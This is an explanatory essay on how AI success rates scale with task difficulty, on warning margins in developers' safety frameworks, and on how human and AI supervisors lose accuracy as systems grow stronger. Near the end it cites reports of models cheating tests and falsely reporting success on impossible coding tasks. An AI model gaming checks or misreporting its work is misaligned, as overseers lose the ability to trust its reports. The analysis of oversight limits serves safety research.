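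A low average can therefore be misleading about individual abilities. With Moss's estimate of the difficulty spread and an individual slope of 1.1, a system that succeeds on 10% of all tasks of a given length succeeds about 70% of the time on tasks that are two standard deviations easier for AI than is typical for that length. If the dangerous ability is one of these easier tasks, AI will acquire it before the average success rate gives any cause for alarm.

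Success rises even more steeply when a project requires several abilities at once. Suppose a dangerous project has five independent parts, each with a slope of 2 and the same 50% point, and fails if any part fails. Success on the whole project rises from 10% to 90% in six months instead of eight. But when the whole project reaches 10%, the success rate on each part is already 63%, and it passed 10% about five months earlier. Testing the parts separately would therefore give earlier warning, if evaluators know what the parts are.

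### Whether a steep curve is safer

The case for steep curves is that they provide a clear boundary. Suppose the easiest task that could cause serious harm is 16 times as long as a system's 50% horizon, or four doublings. With a slope of 2, the system would complete it about once in 3,000 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, it would succeed 8% of the time and have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. For the same gap in task length, the system with the steeper curve is therefore much safer.

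The disadvantage of steep curves is that they give less warning as the gap closes. At 3.6 months per doubling, both systems' successors reach 50% on the harmful task in a little over 14 months. The gradual system's successors pass 10% about 13 months before that, but the steep system's successors pass it only four months before. Tests of the steep system's successors would therefore show almost no success on the harmful task for most of the time available to prepare.

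Experience with easier tasks can add to the surprise. System A from the first section completes 98% of quarter-hour tasks but only 12% of two-hour tasks. A team that gives it ten quarter-hour tasks will probably see no failures, and may then trust it with two-hour tasks, most of which will fail. System B fails more than a third of its quarter-hour tasks, so a team using it would learn early not to rely on it.

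Which argument is stronger depends on what prompts people to raise the alarm. If they wait for successes on the harmful task itself, a steep curve leaves them little time. If they instead raise the alarm when a system reaches 50% on a similar task four doublings shorter, they would have about 14 months before systems reach 50% on the harmful task, whatever the slope. With a steep curve, the risk would remain very low for most of that period.

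A safety margin in task difficulty is therefore more dependable than a low pass mark on the dangerous task. To set one, evaluators need to know how the test task and the dangerous task compare in difficulty for AI, and the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide. Moss estimates that if a task is one standard deviation easier for AI than that time suggests, AI would be able to do it about eight months earlier than expected.

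### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have policies that define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Regulators have used computing power as a substitute for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk.

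Early versions of two of these policies included explicit margins. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed to design tests that models would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with early-warning tests that would leave a buffer. Both companies have since revised their policies.

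A company would need to know the slope to judge whether a buffer in effective compute was large enough, because how much the risk changes within the buffer depends on the slope. Suppose a sixfold increase in effective compute made the horizon four times as long. The success rate on a dangerous task could then rise from 1% to 3% with a slope of 0.6, or to 36% with a slope of 2.

It would also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the assessment found no explicit link between this definition and the capability thresholds. Without that link, nobody can work out how far below a threshold to set the alarm.

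Some thresholds aren't based on success on tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. A model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Including expected acceleration allows some advance notice, but how much depends on Anthropic's own forecast.

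In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. That view comes from METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra did not work on. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it.

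## What steepness implies for human supervision

Evaluators can plot a success curve only for tasks on which they can tell success from failure. For many coding tasks, a program can check the answer. For a legal argument or a research plan, a person has to judge it, and that usually gets harder as the task does. The supervisor therefore also has a success curve, which plots the probability of judging an answer correctly against task difficulty.

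This curve has the same form as the one for multiple-choice tests, with a guessing floor of 50%, because a supervisor who guesses is right half the time. At the supervisor's 50% point, they understand half of the answers well enough to judge them and guess on the rest, so 75% of their judgments are correct.

### An illustration with two supervisors

In this invented example, an AI system has a 50% point of eight hours and a slope of 0.6. Two supervisors check its answers, and both have a 50% point of four hours, one doubling below the system's. One supervisor has a gradual slope of 0.3, and the other has a steep slope of 2. Each accepts the answers they judge correct and rejects the rest.

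| Task length | System's success rate | Correct judgments, gradual supervisor | Correct judgments, steep supervisor | Correct share of accepted answers, gradual | Correct share of accepted answers, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 86% | 82% | 99% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 4 h | 65% | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 8 h | 50% | 71% | 56% | 71% | 56% |
| 16 h | 35% | 68% | 51% | 53% | 36% |
| 32 h | 23% | 64% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

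Without any check, 35% of the answers to 16-hour tasks are correct. The gradual supervisor's check is noisy but raises this to 53%, while the steep supervisor's check raises it only to 36%. On one-hour tasks the steep supervisor is clearly better, so an employer who compared the two only on short tasks would choose the wrong person for the long ones.

In a second example, the supervisors stay the same, but the system's 50% point starts at one hour, two doublings below theirs. On one-hour tasks, the gradual supervisor judges 82% of answers correctly and the steep one 99%. At the recent rate of growth, the system's 50% point reaches 16 hours in a little over 14 months. On 16-hour tasks, the gradual supervisor judges 68% of answers correctly and the steep one 51%. The steep supervisor has gone from almost perfect to almost useless, and most of that drop came in about seven months, as the system's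 50% point rose from two hours to eight.

People can also combine noisy checks to get a more accurate judgment. If 25 gradual supervisors judge the same 16-hour answer and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. With 25 steep supervisors, it is right 54% of the time. But the gradual supervisors' errors may not be independent. If they all understand the same 35% of answers and guess on the rest, the majority is still right only 68% of the time.

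A supervisor can also do worse than a coin toss, so a floor of 50% on their accuracy can be too high. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when AI systems are trained on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. On some hard tasks, wrong answers could then look better to reviewers than right ones.

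### How judges' accuracy changes with difficulty

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately AI judges perform at different levels of difficulty. They had 15 language models judge one another's answers to 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They also had each model attempt every question 64 times, and measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate.

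As questions got harder, the judges accepted fewer correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. One reason is that a judge often solves the question itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging. When judges wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard question, their own solution contained a mistake in 39% of cases.

The strength of the system that wrote the answers had a larger effect on whether judges noticed errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If half of each system's answers were correct and the judge accepted all the correct ones, 76% of the accepted answers from the weaker system would be correct, compared with 55% from the stronger one. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then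 reason consistently from it.

This makes the second example above too optimistic, because the example assumes that the supervisors' curves stay in place as the system improves. If better systems also make mistakes that are harder to spot, the supervisors' 50% points move towards shorter tasks while the system's moves towards longer ones.

Using a more capable judge helped a lot on questions of medium difficulty but much less on hard ones. On hard mathematics questions, the average of the two rates (correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 65%. On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, it was below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of these judges are far weaker than current systems, so these figures are out of date. The pattern may last longer, since the main trends also appeared with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter model.

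A judge can be accurate on average and still be nearly useless on some kinds of cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), AI judges were correct about 96–97% of the time overall but only 60–70% of the time on ambiguous cases. With the basic prompt, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous cases. Ambiguity isn't quite the same as difficulty, because the verdict counted as correct may itself be debatable.

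*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic evaluators with human verdicts on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. An AI judge accepted 39.9% of failures and rejected 1.8% of successes. None of the four evaluators did better than a rule that always answers "compliant" at judging whether agents had followed company policy, which the human annotators also found hard.

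How often experts answer questions correctly limits how well they can label them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts score about 90% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and at most 72% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, so these figures could understate how well experts judge answers.

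Help from AI doesn't automatically improve human judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judging a model's answers gained no overall advantage from structured assistance over freely consulting that model. In the second study, experts found many of the AI-written research guidelines unhelpful, so better assistance might have worked.

People and AI judges also find different cases hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which examines judgments of written summaries, reports only a weak correlation between the cases each group finds difficult. AI judges had more trouble checking a summary's claims against its source, and people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. A curve showing how a supervisor's performance falls with difficulty therefore needs a scale based on what that supervisor finds hard. The time a task takes a person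 may be a poor guide to how hard its answer is for an AI judge to check.

### When the judge is weaker than the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a general model of how supervision weakens as the gap in capability grows. They treat supervision as a game between a supervisor and a stronger system. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess:

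P(supervisor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_supervisor) / 400))

The supervisor's chance of winning follows a logistic curve, with the gap in ratings as the difficulty. Every 400 points added to the gap divides the supervisor's odds of winning by ten. A supervisor with the same rating as the system wins 50% of the time, one who is 100 points behind wins 36%, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

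These ratings measure skill at one kind of supervision, which can rise faster or more slowly than general ability. Engels and colleagues model this skill as a straight-line function of general ability, with a flat stretch at each end, and fit it separately for supervisors and systems. The steeper the system's line, the more each gain in its general ability reduces the supervisor's chance of winning. Where the line is flat, the system can become much more capable without becoming harder to supervise.

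The second pattern appeared in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better, but more capable debaters did no better than weaker ones. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

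This is encouraging, but supervision by debate succeeded only an estimated 51.7% of the time when the strongest system was 400 points above the initial judge in general ability, even with the best number of intermediate judges. A judge who picked sides at random would be right 50% of the time. The experiments also used fixed sets of questions. In practice, people would give a stronger system harder questions, and a judge whose accuracy fell steeply with difficulty could fail on those even if the debaters were no more persuasive.

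### Training on easy examples and relying on hard ones

Developers could avoid judging hard answers altogether. They would train a system on easy examples, which people can label reliably, and hope that the training carries over. Hase and colleagues measured how well this works as a share:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

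All three accuracies are for hard test questions. The experiments used four sets of questions and several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments with Llama-2-70B, easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the gap. The share was smaller when the training and test questions differed more in difficulty. On college science questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

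Easy examples were sometimes better for training because their labels were more reliable. In one experiment, training on easy examples with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard examples with 20% wrong. Supervisors who are slightly unreliable on hard tasks may therefore help more by labelling easy ones.

However, training on easy examples can recover most of the gap and still leave a system less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose its accuracy on hard questions is 40% without training, 50% after training on hard examples and 49% after training on easy ones. Training on easy examples has recovered 90% of the gap, but the system still fails more than half of the hard questions. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder on every difficulty scale they used.

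Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, instead trained evaluators, which are models that score other models' solutions. They trained the evaluators on only the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, then used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from all levels. That model solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier system trained with answers from every level.

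Most of the gain was on easy problems. In the runs that used human labels for each step, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easier levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the two harder ones. That is an increase from 32 to 39 of 262 hard problems, which could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from experiments in which an evaluator helped choose among many solutions, where its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on harder problems.

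Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They used six sets of questions:

| Question set | Content | Questions | Language models used to estimate difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
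| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | the hardest level of competition problems | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

One study estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model and divided every question set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. It then trained seven language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

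The gains were largest in groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For example, after training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a model did well on neighboring groups but much worse from about the middle of the range. Training on distant groups sometimes lowered accuracy below its level without training. On ARC, there were almost no gains in any direction. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models but little for the Llama models.

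Kordi and colleagues use heatmaps to show the change in accuracy for each pair of groups, but give no average effect. Individual changes are noisy in the smaller sets. A tenth of GSM8K is about 132 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The decline with distance is more convincing than any single change because it appears across several models and sets of questions.

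Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement with earlier work partly to how difficulty is defined. Hase and colleagues mostly used human scales, which had little relation to difficulty for language models. The strongest correlation in any set was 0.56, with answer length in MATH. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth of its set for language models. Sorting questions into ten groups instead of two or three also revealed declines that a comparison between "easy" and "hard" could miss.

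The two studies also compare training on easy examples with different baselines. Hase and colleagues used training on hard examples as the baseline, while Kordi and colleagues used no further training. If hard examples add one percentage point and easy examples add 0.9, the first method shows that easy examples recover 90% of the gain, and the second shows almost no gain. Kordi and colleagues also started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so a few more examples may have had less to add. Their hardest groups may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, because the Rasch model doesn't separate faulty questions from hard ones.

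How hard examples are for people determines which ones they can label, and how hard tasks are for AI determines how far training on those labels has to carry over. If the two kinds of difficulty are only weakly related, examples that are easy for people will include many that are hard for AI. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues' results were so good, but it gives less reason to expect similar results on tasks that are hard for both people and AI.

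Even good transfer in such tests may not carry over to real use. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use only easy labels or no labels at all. A language model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's view lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Developers would not see such a drop without reliable labels for the hard tasks.

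### What spot checks on easy tasks can establish

Suppose a supervisor can reliably judge tasks of up to an hour and checks 100 one-hour tasks. The table shows how many failures to expect from systems with different 50% points.

| System's 50% point | Expected failures, slope 0.6 | Expected failures, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 23 | 2 |
| 16 h | 8 | almost none |
| 64 h | 3 | almost none |

If the system's curve is gradual, supervisors can use the number of failures on short tasks to estimate performance on long ones. With a known slope of 0.6, eight failures give a 50% point of about 16 hours, although sampling error alone makes anything from about 7 to 46 hours plausible. Lapses would make the estimate too low. If five of the eight failures were lapses, the other three would give a 50% point of about 55 hours.

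If the curve is steep, checks on one-hour tasks can't distinguish a system that fails most 16-hour tasks from one that completes nearly all of them. If a system succeeds on all 100 one-hour tasks checked, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 97%. Its success rate on 16-hour tasks would then be at least 75% if the slope is 0.6, but could be as low as 1% if the slope is 2.

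Spot checks are more useful for a steep curve when performance drops on tasks the supervisor can judge. If a system's 50% point is 30 minutes and its slope is 2, checks at several task lengths will show a clear boundary, and the supervisor will know not to rely on the system for two-hour tasks. Checks near the upper limit of what the supervisor can judge are therefore more useful than the same number of checks on very easy tasks.

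These calculations assume that the supervisor knows the slope and that the same curve continues into harder work. Neither assumption is safe, especially since a system may behave differently on tasks it can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Spot checks on easy tasks would reveal little of this behavior, because cheating offers less advantage when a system can solve the task.

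As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Non-experts could then supervise the system, and researchers could check their verdicts against the experts' judgments or the known results. An experiment with tasks at several levels of difficulty could measure both the system's curve and the supervisors' curve, including the range where the supervisors start to guess.
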